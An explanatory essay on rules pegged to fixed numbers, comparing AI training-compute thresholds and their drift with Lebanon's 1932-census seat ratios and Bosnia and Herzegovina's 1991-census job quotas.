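# Fixed thresholds in AI governance and the problem of keeping them current

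## Rules tied to a number, and how the number goes out of date

Many laws, treaties and company policies are *pegged rules*, meaning that a stated number, list or count determines what they apply to or how they divide power. The peg can be a company's yearly revenue, the amount of computing that went into an AI model, or a head count that decides how many parliamentary seats each religious community gets. Lawmakers usually fix the peg once, using the facts of that year, and the facts then change. Lebanon based the division of its parliamentary seats on a 1932 census and has not held another census since.

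AI governance relies heavily on rules tied to fixed numbers, but the facts behind those numbers change within months. A threshold that covered only the few most advanced models when a legislature voted on it can, two years later, cover dozens of ordinary models and miss smaller ones that can do the same things. Whether anyone corrects the threshold depends on who has the power to change it and who would lose from the change.

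### Why lawmakers write numbers into rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Its examples come from many areas of law. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

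With thresholds like these, a business can tell from its own accounts whether the rule applies, and an inspector can check the answer without judging how dangerous or important the business is. Vaguer criteria leave room for a company to decide that the rule doesn't cover it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and many filed nothing.

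A number can also settle a dispute. Parties that will never agree on how much power each deserves, or on how risky AI is, may still agree on a number. Once it is written into the rule, they don't have to repeat the argument every year. This benefit also makes the number hard to revise, since any proposal to change it reopens the dispute.

The number is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Revenue stands in for the ability to cope with paperwork, and user numbers for a platform's influence on society. As Bommasani and colleagues note, most risks rise gradually while a threshold applies at a single point, and lawmakers end up regulating what they can measure. Both problems exist from the day the rule takes effect. A third can develop later, as the proxy becomes a less accurate measure of what it stands for.

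### What AI rules are pegged to

Most AI laws with a threshold use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, describes several advantages of this measure. Developers can calculate it easily before training starts, and outsiders can potentially check it without seeing how the model works. It is hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms and university researchers. Heim sees the threshold only as a trigger for a closer look at a model, and he would leave the harms of particular uses to other laws.

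*Capability tiers* come closer to what regulators worry about. A tier is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. AI companies use tiers in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, has a "High" tier for models that could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. But nobody can test a model for an ability until the model exists, and by then it is too late to impose precautions on its training. People also disagree about which tests to trust.

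Other fixed numbers limit who can sit on a governing body. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has forty seats, and no more than two members may share a nationality, regardless of how AI research is distributed among countries.

### Counting training compute

Engineers count training compute in *floating-point operations*, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs each second.

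A language model consists of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and it processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain how to get from these to a total. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six, so that

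C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The word "active" matters for models known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Only that part counts towards N.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good worked example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 by 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that includes the extra work long texts cause and comes to 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut's result is about 6% too low.

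A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips achieved. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, which is good enough for Llama 3.1 405B, well above 10^25 FLOP, but less reliable for a model close to the threshold. Many developers publish neither set of inputs. The research group Epoch AI then has to infer compute from a model's test scores, with an average error of 2.2-fold. Its list of models over 10^25 FLOP came with 22 others that it could not confidently place below the threshold.

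### Drift in two directions

*Drift* is a change in a rule's effect that happens when the world changes but the rule's text stays the same. Political scientists took the idea from *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004), which found that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but protected people less well than before, because the risks of working life had changed. The simplest case is a cash benefit that gradually loses value to inflation.

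A compute threshold goes out of date in two ways at once. The first is that the largest models keep growing. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At 4.5-fold a year, tenfold growth takes about 1.5 years (log 10 ÷ log 4.5). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, which shortens that time to about 17 months. A threshold set at the frontier is therefore a tenth of the frontier level after about a year and a half, and the rule covers every model in between.

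Heim wrote in April 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list of models, which runs to about mid-2025, puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and includes 33 models at or above 10^25. In a separate analysis of how many models will cross such thresholds, Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either deal with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

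Better training methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A common estimate is that it falls threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At a threefold annual decline, the compute needed to match Llama 3.1 405B would fall from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^25 after one year and 0.4 × 10^25 after two. After roughly fifteen months, a developer could build a model as able as Meta's and stay under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

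The threefold figure is less solid than the growth figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, but it supports a claim about training only indirectly, because it starts from the falling price of running models and strips out competition and cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, or ninefold when it follows only frontier models. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Across that range, the compute needed to train a model with Llama-level ability falls below 10^25 after anywhere from four months to nearly two years.

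A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of compute used. One is the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at large scale, developers working far below a threshold benefit less, and abilities that once required compute above the threshold become achievable below it more slowly than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Threefold a year is a usable working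 figure, towards the low end of most estimates.

The two trends require opposite corrections, so the change needed to a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP depends on its purpose.

| Years later | To keep its distance from the frontier (× 4.5 a year) | To keep catching the same ability (÷ 3 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
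| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After two years, the corrected thresholds are already about 180-fold apart, so a regulator must decide what the threshold is for before updating it. Erben and colleagues favour tracking the frontier, and would set the threshold to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models. Regulators have limited staff, and a lower threshold would cover many old models as well. Society may also build defences against an ability that once looked alarming.

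All this applies to an *absolute threshold*, which is set at a fixed value. A *relative threshold* moves with a reference point, such as one tenth of the largest known training run, so it follows the frontier without a new vote. It becomes outdated as a measure of any given ability even faster than an absolute threshold does, because it rises while the compute needed for that ability falls.

Cheaper hardware also makes a threshold go out of date. It lets more developers afford a training run that exceeds the threshold, though, as Heim points out, it doesn't change the relationship between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost a tenth as much after about six years, and a threshold that once exempted small developers would begin to cover them.

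### Numbers that divide power

Constitutions have contained rules tied to numbers for much longer. *Power-sharing* is an arrangement that guarantees each main community in a divided society a part in government. Typically the communities govern in coalition, run some of their own affairs, hold public posts in proportion to their size and can veto decisions that threaten them. The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the theory under the name "consociation", but began using "power-sharing" as a synonym because his critics found the original word hard to pronounce (Lijphart 1998).

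Power-sharing can be *corporate*, with the groups and their shares specified in advance, or *liberal*, with shares that depend on votes. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary introduced these terms; Lijphart calls the same distinction pre-determination and self-determination. Bochsler, in *Quotas in a Liberal World*, associates the corporate model with fixed identities, ethnic quotas and group vetoes, and the liberal model with proportional elections and freedom for people to change how they identify.

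A liberal arrangement resets the shares at every election, while a corporate arrangement keeps the founders' shares until somebody amends them, so they can go out of date as the population changes. They are fixed to give a community that fears being outvoted a guarantee no election can take away.

The list of groups can go out of date as well as the shares. *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes* (Stojanović, 2018) looks at citizens who belong to none of the named communities in corporate systems, including Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Lebanon and South Tyrol. These "Others" are often shut out of politics, and the European Court of Human Rights has found some of the exclusions discriminatory. *Litigating Policy Drift* calls a stuck threshold "interval freezing" and a stuck list "categorical freezing".

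### Who can move the number

An *update rule* sets who may change a pegged number, when, and on what evidence. It may require only a regulator's decision, or it may require a constitutional amendment. For compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues compare an automatic link to the largest training run, reviews at set intervals, and continuous assessment by an expert body. They lean towards the expert body but concede that it needs a lot of skilled staff and leaves developers less certain about future requirements.

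The *fallback* is what applies if an update is due and nobody makes it. It is usually the old number, so anyone who benefits from that number can keep it by preventing agreement. If the rule instead lapsed or switched to an automatic formula, they would have a reason to negotiate.

*Ossification* is the state of an institution that can no longer revise its rules, although most of those involved agree they are out of date. Drift can also happen without ossification, as when a legislature leaves a number unchanged because the majority likes the result or because nobody has looked at it for years. Time may make the problem worse. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* argues that drift can generate political feedback of its own, much as a new law does. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold value, to avoid ossification in AI policy.

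Making updates easy creates a different danger, *capture*, in which those who gain from the result steer an update or the measurement behind it. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest known training run. If a company discloses a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and Llama 3.1 405B is out of scope. If the company keeps quiet and the largest known run is 10^26, the threshold is 10^25 and Llama 3.1 405B is in scope. Erben and colleagues warn of strategic disclosure under all three of their designs. Developers could also exploit the conventions for counting compute. When a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the total could be 10^26 or, under the convention Erben and colleagues recommend for practicality, still 10^25. They admit that a developer could use this convention to hide compute.

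Four questions bring out how any pegged rule will behave as the facts change:

1. What is pegged, and what is the number supposed to stand for?
2. Who can change it, and whose consent do they need?
3. Who gains from delay, and who gains from change?
4. What applies if nobody makes the update?

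## Lebanon: parliamentary seats based on the 1932 census

Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats, public posts and three highest offices among religious communities, known as sects. The state recognises eighteen of them. The largest Christian sect is the Maronites, and the largest Muslim sects are the Sunnis and the Shiites. The seat rules also class the smaller Druze community as Muslim. This system is a form of corporate power-sharing, and its fixed shares go back to a census taken in 1932, when France governed the country.

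### Whom the census counted

France took over this part of the Ottoman Empire after the First World War. In September 1920 its high commissioner, General Gouraud, created Greater Lebanon by joining mostly Christian Mount Lebanon to mostly Muslim coastal cities and farming regions. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, puts Christians at two-thirds or more of Mount Lebanon's population but only about half of Greater Lebanon's.

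Christians and Muslims were so close in number that the result of any census depended on how officials treated emigrants. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had left in the decades before the war, most for the Americas, as the local silk industry declined. The great majority were Christian. Christian leaders wanted to count them as full citizens who contributed to the country's wealth, while Muslim leaders objected that most of them paid no taxes. As a compromise, the first census, in 1921, included only emigrants who paid tax, which raised the Christian share from 50.8% to 53.4%. Muslim leaders, who rejected the new borders altogether, called for a boycott.

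Ten years later, Muslim politicians asked for a new count. The Sunni deputy Abdallah Beyhum introduced two bills for a census, hoping it would lead to a more even division of power. Parliament passed census laws at the end of 1931. The count was chaotic. One Muslim leader urged Shiites and Druze to register as Sunnis, and another asked to be listed as Syrian. Afterwards, the Maronite patriarch complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders complained about the inclusion of Armenian refugees.

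Modern sources put the Christian share in 1932 anywhere from 50% to 59%. The figures all come from the same census and differ in which emigrants they include. One dividing line is 30 August 1924, when Lebanese nationality came into being. People who had emigrated before that date had to apply for it. Jaulin's tables, which draw on the official gazette, allow four versions:

| Who is included | Total | Christian share |
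|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 793,396 | 50.0% |
| Residents and emigrants who left after 30 August 1924 | 861,399 | 52.5% |
| Residents and tax-paying emigrants | 875,252 | 53.3% |
| Residents and all registered emigrants | 1,048,383 | 58.5% |

The Lebanese government sent the 53.3% figure to French officials for dividing up public posts. It appears to cover residents and tax-paying emigrants, because adding those two groups in Jaulin's tables gives 181,842 Sunnis and 159,782 Shiites, exactly the government's numbers. Jaulin instead takes the figure to be roughly the count of residents and post-1924 emigrants.

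Christians made up half of Lebanon's residents and Muslims 48.7%. The Christian share was a few points higher in the version officials used to allocate posts. Christian shares near 59% include every registered emigrant, and writers sometimes pair them with the wrong total. For example, Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) pairs 58.7% with the total of 875,252.

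The 50.0% depended on the 32,000 members of the Armenian churches, without whom Muslim residents would have outnumbered Christian ones by about 21,500. The political scientist Rania Maktabi wrote in a 1999 paper, quoted in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, that Muslims had been the majority since the creation of modern Lebanon and that there was "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". Jaulin's figures for residents don't show a Muslim majority, but they put Christians only slightly ahead.

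### A temporary ratio

The ratio of Christian to Muslim seats that Lebanon used for the next half-century came out of negotiations in the summer of 1943, as France was giving up control. The French had appointed Ayoub Tabet, a Protestant, as head of state to organise elections. Tabet put all emigrants who had claimed Lebanese nationality on the electoral roll, whether or not they paid tax. He gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber.

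Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the elections and asked Egypt and Iraq to lobby the British, whose troops had helped take Beirut from the Vichy regime two years earlier. The Egyptian prime minister and the French representative agreed on 29 seats for Christians and 24 for Muslims. Then Edward Spears, the British representative, suggested a ratio of six Christians to five Muslims, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

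The six-to-five ratio gave Christians 54.5% of the seats, which matches none of the four versions of the 1932 census. The census had shown that the two sides were close in size, and the negotiators chose a ratio that both would accept. Jaulin concludes that demographic figures can be shaped to fit a political agreement, although people usually assume the agreement follows the figures.

The same summer, the Maronite leader Béchara al-Khoury and the Sunni leader Riad al-Solh reached a wider verbal agreement, the National Pact. Under the pact, the president is a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shiite, as Salamey (2009) describes in *Failing Consociationalism in Lebanon and Integrative Options*. The six-to-five ratio applied to public appointments as well as to elected seats. The presidency had been less clearly reserved before the pact. In 1932 a Muslim,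 Mohammad al-Jisr, stood for it, and the French high commissioner postponed the election because he feared al-Jisr would win.

Under Spears's proposal, a new census was supposed to follow so that the ratio could be updated, but nobody set a date for it, and the temporary ratio applied in the meantime. Al-Khoury, who became president, kept putting the census off. When the Sunni Najjadeh movement raised the matter in 1946, Pierre Gemayel, leader of the Christian Phalange party, answered that emigrants had as much right to be counted as anyone else. Al-Khoury refused to reopen the ratio, citing the outcry over Tabet's attempt to change it. The six-to-five ratio remained in force until 1989.

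### What the Taif Agreement changed

The revision came only after a civil war that lasted from 1975 to 1990. In 1989 Lebanese deputies met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed on terms for ending the war. They had been elected in 1972, and the war had prevented any election since.

The Taif Agreement gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament. The equal split also applied to the cabinet and senior posts, as the US State Department notes in its *2019 Report on International Religious Freedom*. The agreement moved much of the president's power to the prime minister and the cabinet, but the same sects kept the three top offices.

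Equal seats lowered the Christian share of parliament only from 54.5% to 50%. Elizabeth Picard, a political scientist whom Jaulin cites, put Christians at 40% of the population in the 1990s. The new ratio was therefore also negotiated, and this time the negotiators didn't tie it to any population count.

Picard adds that Christians had half the seats but less than half the power. Each seat is reserved for a particular sect, but all voters in a district vote for all its seats, whatever their religion. Under the district boundaries of 1992 and 1996, Muslim voters elected most of the Christian deputies, so Christian parties could not count on those deputies to block a decision.

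The agreement presented equal shares as a step toward a parliament without sectarian seats, after which a Senate would represent the religious communities. The agreement set no deadline for either change, and Lebanon has made neither, so the temporary arrangement has continued by default, as the 1943 one did.

### How far the population has shifted

Later figures on the sects come from private researchers and journalists, who work from the civil registry and the electoral roll. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives each sect's share of registered citizens in 2006, including those abroad. The Nation cites *The Economist*'s analysis of voter lists that appeared on an Interior Ministry website in 2016, apparently by accident. Annahar's 2019 estimate comes from the Beirut research firm Information International, which projected the number of Lebanese nationals worldwide from the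 2018 voter numbers.

| Year | Population measured | Christian | Sunni | Shiite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Residents | 50.0% | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| 1932 | Residents and all registered emigrants | 58.5% | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| 2006 | Registered citizens, at home and abroad | 35.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2016 | Registered voters | 21% (Maronites only) | 28% | 29% |
| 2018 | Nationals, at home and abroad | 30.6% | 31.3% | 31.6% |

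The second and last rows give the fairest comparison because both include people abroad, and between them the Christian share nearly halved. No official count of residents exists to compare with the 1932 figure of 50.0%. The *Country overview* from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) puts Christians at about 32.4% of the total population.

All figures based on voter lists have known faults. According to L'Orient Today's *Mapping Lebanon I*, the Interior Ministry registers citizens over 21 automatically, so emigrants stay on the roll. People whose deaths are never reported by their families also stay on it until they would have turned 100. Other citizens are missing because nobody registered their birth. These errors could change a community's share by some percentage points, but they probably don't explain a fall of this size.

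The Monthly attributes the shift mainly to higher birth rates among Muslims. It also cites a 1994 decree that gave citizenship to 153,452 people, or about 202,500 including marriages and births. Nearly four in five were Muslim.

Parliament has 128 seats, 64 for Christians and 64 for Muslims. Information International estimates that there is one Christian deputy for about every 26,000 Christian nationals and one Muslim deputy for about every 60,000 Muslims. Shiites were clearly fewer than Sunnis in 1932 and are now about as numerous, but the highest office open to them is still speaker of parliament.

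### Why there has been no second census

Country Studies, a reference series on the world's countries, describes the lack of a new census as deliberate government policy. Christians, especially Maronites, fear that an official Muslim majority would end their privileges. They have the most to lose, but Sunni and Druze politicians could also lose if a count led Shiites to demand a larger share of the Muslim half of the seats. Some leaders in every sect also owe their posts to the present formula.

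These groups are well placed to prevent a census. The last one required two acts of parliament, and half of today's deputies hold Christian seats. Salamey describes a state in which many sects can each veto public decisions. Opponents can keep a census off the agenda without having to win a public argument about it.

The secrecy protects very little information. Rabih Haber, who runs the polling company Statistics Lebanon, told The Nation that his firm had counted every citizen, village by village. He would not share the results, but said they would not surprise the average Lebanese. An official census would add a figure that the government could not disown. It would not change the allocation of seats by itself, because Taif set equal shares without reference to population, but Muslim parties could cite the figure in any negotiation over those shares. Maktabi thinks the fear of what would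 follow is exaggerated.

The 1932 census still affects citizenship and voting. According to Maktabi, people who apply for citizenship have to prove that their family appears in it. Voters must cast their ballots where their family is registered, so some travel for hours to a place where they have never lived.

### Empty offices and postponed elections

Parliament elects the president, and a third of its members can prevent the vote by staying away. Rival blocs have done this repeatedly. The presidency was vacant from November 2007 to May 2008, from May 2014 to October 2016, and from October 2022 to January 2025, when parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun. The blocs disagreed over candidates and alliances, but all accepted that the president would be a Maronite.

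Parliament has also extended its own term. Deputies elected in 2009 stayed until 2018, citing the war in neighbouring Syria. In the latest extension, on 9 March 2026, deputies voted 76 to 41 to postpone that May's elections by two years. A week earlier, Hezbollah, the Shiite party and armed group allied with Iran, had opened fire on Israel and drawn Lebanon into a regional war. Kayssi (2026), in *An Extension Under Fire*, reports that Israeli strikes had displaced some 800,000 people by the time of the vote.

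Nobody in the chamber argued that elections could take place on time. The main Christian parties wanted a delay of a few months or a year, but the speaker, Nabih Berri, put only the two-year proposal to a vote. One argument for extending the term was based on the division of offices by sect. If parliament's term expired and the government then fell, the Shiite speaker's post would be empty and the Sunni prime minister would be only a caretaker, leaving the Maronite president as the only fully empowered authority in the middle of a war. The Constitutional Council upheld the extension in April but, as International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026) records, stressed that it should be shortened if conditions allowed.

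The dispute over emigrants has also returned. Under a 2017 law, Lebanese abroad would elect six deputies of their own, although in the last two elections they voted for all 128 seats at home. The Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, lead the campaign to keep the wider vote, according to L'Orient Today's *Hajjar sets vote for May 3, diaspora to vote 1 week earlier*. Hezbollah and Berri's Amal movement prefer the six seats. Christians made up more than half of the expatriates who registered for an earlier election, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Christians Represent More than Half of Lebanese Expatriates Registered for Upcoming Elections*. Each side was defending the option that suited it best in light of the 2022 results, according to *الانتخابات النيابيّة اللبنانيّة 2026* (2025), an article on the planned elections in the magazine of General Security, Lebanon's security directorate.

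Reform talks resumed in October 2026 with ten proposals on matters including the expatriate vote and the electoral districts, according to Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026). In Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026), deputy speaker Elias Bou Saab says everyone at the committee's meeting agreed the current law had gaps. Some drafts would finally create the Senate envisaged at Taif. But the Lebanese Forces refuse to discuss a new electoral law until the state has dealt with Hezbollah's weapons, and they want early elections under the existing one. On 1 December the cabinet approved a bill that would introduce a quota for women, as the social affairs minister announced in MTV Lebanon's *السيّد*.

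### Whether the frozen shares caused the breakdowns

Salamey argues that the fighting of 1958, 1975 and 2008 had the same root cause, a growing community that had too little power and no way to get more through the political system. He traces this pattern in Beirut, whose population rose from 450,000 in 1960 to 1.25 million in 1975. Poor Shiites from the countryside settled in the southern suburbs but did not gain seats there to match their numbers, either in parliament or on local councils. The first front line of the civil war ran between a Shiite suburb and the Christian one next to it.

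Some of this has little to do with the ratio of Christians to Muslims. A new census might have brought Muslims more seats in parliament, but the Shiites of the suburbs would still have had to vote in their home villages. The violence of 2008 is also hard to blame on the 1932 figures, because Christians and Muslims had held equal numbers of seats for years by then, and Shiites fought Sunnis and Druze in the clashes.

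For the later period, Salamey cites a telephone survey of 300 people in and around Beirut. Among supporters of the camp led by Shiite parties, 77% came from families with roots outside the city. In the opposing camp, 62% had roots in the city. Newcomers and established families tended to back different sides, but the survey can't show whether unequal representation led them to fight.

Timing is also a problem, because populations change gradually while Lebanon's crises have tended to arrive with wars in the region. By 1975 Palestinian armed groups were operating from Lebanese territory, and Syria and Israel both sent in troops during the war that followed. Kayssi also links the country's missed deadlines since the 1950s to both cross-border conflicts and domestic deadlock. The war of March 2026 began when Hezbollah attacked Israel to avenge the killing of Iran's supreme leader, a decision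 unrelated to parliamentary seats.

However, foreign involvement is partly a result of the system. Salamey notes that the sects looked abroad for support because the state was too weak to protect its citizens. Their foreign sponsors then influenced how the Lebanese divided power. Britain and Egypt helped set the 1943 ratio, and Saudi Arabia hosted the 1989 talks. Qatar brokered the Doha Accord, which ended the 2008 clashes and, according to The Nation, gave more power to the Shiites whom Hezbollah represents.

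Salamey's other explanation is that sectarian leaders captured the state. They traded votes across sectarian lines at elections, shared out public jobs among their followers and passed seats down within their families. Such leaders can accept a change in the ratio as long as posts still go to sects, which helps explain why Taif altered so little. Picard also thinks that correcting the numbers would not be enough to reform Lebanon. She dismisses the "demographic obsession" of many analysts because the country is not governed by simple majority.

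The evidence supports a more limited claim than Salamey's. The fixed shares gave growing communities a lasting grievance and no peaceful procedure for resolving it. Lebanon revised its division of power in 1989 and 2008, both times only after fighting. But the grievance would not have turned into war without armed groups and foreign sponsors.

Defenders of fixed shares argue that Lebanon would be worse off without them. Haber told The Nation that if seats followed the true numbers, Muslims would hold a permanent majority and "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". Others point out that the civil war in Syria did not set off another one in Lebanon. That is weak evidence, since many things besides the seat ratio could have kept the peace, and Maktabi calls the result "exclusionary stability". The worry about minorities is harder to dismiss, because a guarantee matters most to a community that has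 become too small to protect itself at the polls. But Lebanon could keep equal seats without hiding the numbers. If it published a census, Christian parties would have to defend their seats openly as protection for a minority, and Shiite parties could ask why that protection should include the presidency.

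## Bosnia and Herzegovina: offices shared by the 1991 census and the 1995 peace agreement

Unlike Lebanon, which has avoided a new census, Bosnia and Herzegovina held one in 2013, but it still distributes many posts by the census of 1991. The country's main groups, the mostly Muslim Bosniaks, the mostly Orthodox Serbs and the mostly Catholic Croats, fought for nearly four years after Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992. The war displaced much of the population, as armed forces drove people of other groups out of the areas they held.

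The Dayton Agreement ended the war in 1995, after 44 months of intermittent negotiations, and Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the agreement. The constitution divides the state into two parts, called Entities, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) sets out. Most Bosniaks and Croats live in the Federation, and most Serbs live in Republika Srpska.

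### Seats and vetoes for three peoples

Three people share the office of head of state. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat member of this presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. Each voter in the Federation can vote for a candidate for only one of its two seats. Bosniaks outnumber Croats there by about three to one, so they can decide who fills the Croat seat if enough of them vote in that race.

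Both chambers of parliament must approve every law. Candidates of any background can stand for the House of Representatives, but the House of Peoples consists of five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. The Bosniak and Croat members of the Federation's own upper house, also called the House of Peoples, choose the ten delegates from their groups. Republika Srpska's assembly chooses the five Serbs.

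Each group can block decisions in the state House of Peoples. If three of a group's five delegates declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people, the proposal needs a majority within each of the three groups. After the 2022 election, the main Croat party, HDZ BiH, and the main Serb party, SNSD, each had three delegates, so each could start this procedure alone. The Entities also have a veto, and four of Republika Srpska's five delegates can use it. A presidency member who loses a vote can also appeal to the politicians of their own group or Entity, who can cancel the decision by a two-thirds majority.

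### The list of peoples and the old census

Bosnia and Herzegovina shares out offices on two separate bases. One is a list in the constitution, which names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and gives them equal numbers of seats, whatever their share of the population. Everyone else belongs to the "Others", who include Jews, Roma and people who decline to identify with a group, often because their parents came from different ones. Others cannot stand for the presidency or sit in the state House of Peoples. No census result can change this, because the rule doesn't refer to a census.

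The other fixed reference point is the 1991 census. OHR, the international office that oversees the peace agreement, says in its *Brief submitted by the High Representative* that the Federation's constitution requires the 1991 results for "any calculations requiring population data". Later amendments tie the groups' shares of public jobs to that census until refugees have returned as Annex 7 of the peace agreement promised.

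The 1991 census figures are used deliberately, because they describe the population that the peace agreement was supposed to restore. Switching to post-war numbers would have given a larger share of the jobs to the groups that had driven their neighbours out, and refugees would have had less reason to come back.

But the condition for replacing the rule, implementation of Annex 7, has no deadline. OHR's *Decision Enacting Amendments to the Constitution of the Federation* (October 2022) noted that nobody had declared the annex implemented. Many refugees have built lives elsewhere and will probably never return, so a transitional rule could last indefinitely.

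### The census of 2013

Bosnia held its only post-war census so far in October 2013 but did not publish the results until the end of June 2016. The delay came from a dispute over who counted as a resident, since many Bosnians worked or studied abroad while keeping a home in the country. Officials in Republika Srpska wanted to leave out people who did not live there permanently. The state statistics agency included many of these people, so the officials refused to recognise the results and published their own count for Republika Srpska, about 1.17 million people instead of the agency's 1.23 million.

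A few thousand people could decide whether Bosniaks were an absolute majority. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) puts them at 50.11% of the population, which is above half by only about 4,000 people. (The Court's judgment prints 50.01%, but its percentages add up to 100 only with the higher figure.)

| | Whole country, 1991 | Whole country, 2013 | Federation, 1991 | Federation, 2013 | Republika Srpska, 1991 | Republika Srpska, 2013 |
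|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 4.38 | 3.53 | 2.7 | 2.22 | 1.6 | 1.23 |
| Bosniaks | 43.5% | 50.1% | 52.3% | 70.4% | 28% | 14% |
| Croats | 17.4% | 15.4% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| Serbs | 31.2% | 30.8% | 17.6% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 81.5% |
| Others | 7.9% | 3.7% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

The Serb share of the national population hardly changed, but the ethnic makeup of each Entity changed drastically. The number of Serbs on the Federation's territory fell from about 475,000 to 55,000, and the number of Bosniaks on Republika Srpska's territory fell from about 450,000 to 170,000.

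If the Federation shared out 1,000 public jobs in exact proportion to the 1991 census, 176 would go to Serbs and 523 to Bosniaks. Under the 2013 census, Serbs would get 25 and Bosniaks 704, while the number for Croats would barely change. In Republika Srpska, switching to the 2013 census would halve the Bosniak share and raise the Serb share from 555 to 815 jobs per 1,000. The majority in each Entity would gain from an update, and the minorities whom the old census was meant to protect would lose. The drawback of keeping the old figures is that Serbs in the Federation would be due about seven times as many jobs as their present numbers would give them.

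### Sejdić and Finci: the right to stand

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the list of peoples at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009 the Court ruled that barring them from the presidency and the House of Peoples had no objective and reasonable justification and was discriminatory.

Later applicants won similar cases. Azra Zornić had declared herself simply a citizen of Bosnia. Ilijaz Pilav was a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska, where only a Serb can win the presidency seat. Judging from the 2013 figures, about 390,000 residents, or 11% of the population, belonged to a group whose members could not become president from where they lived. This count combines the Others with members of the three peoples who lived in the "wrong" Entity.

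Bosnia has not carried out any of these rulings. The Court can find a violation but cannot rewrite the constitution, whereas American courts have drawn new electoral districts when legislatures failed to. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, is responsible for enforcement. In June 2024 the Committee noted that Bosnia had held four general elections under rules the Court had found discriminatory. It added that compliance would require changing both the constitution and the election law.

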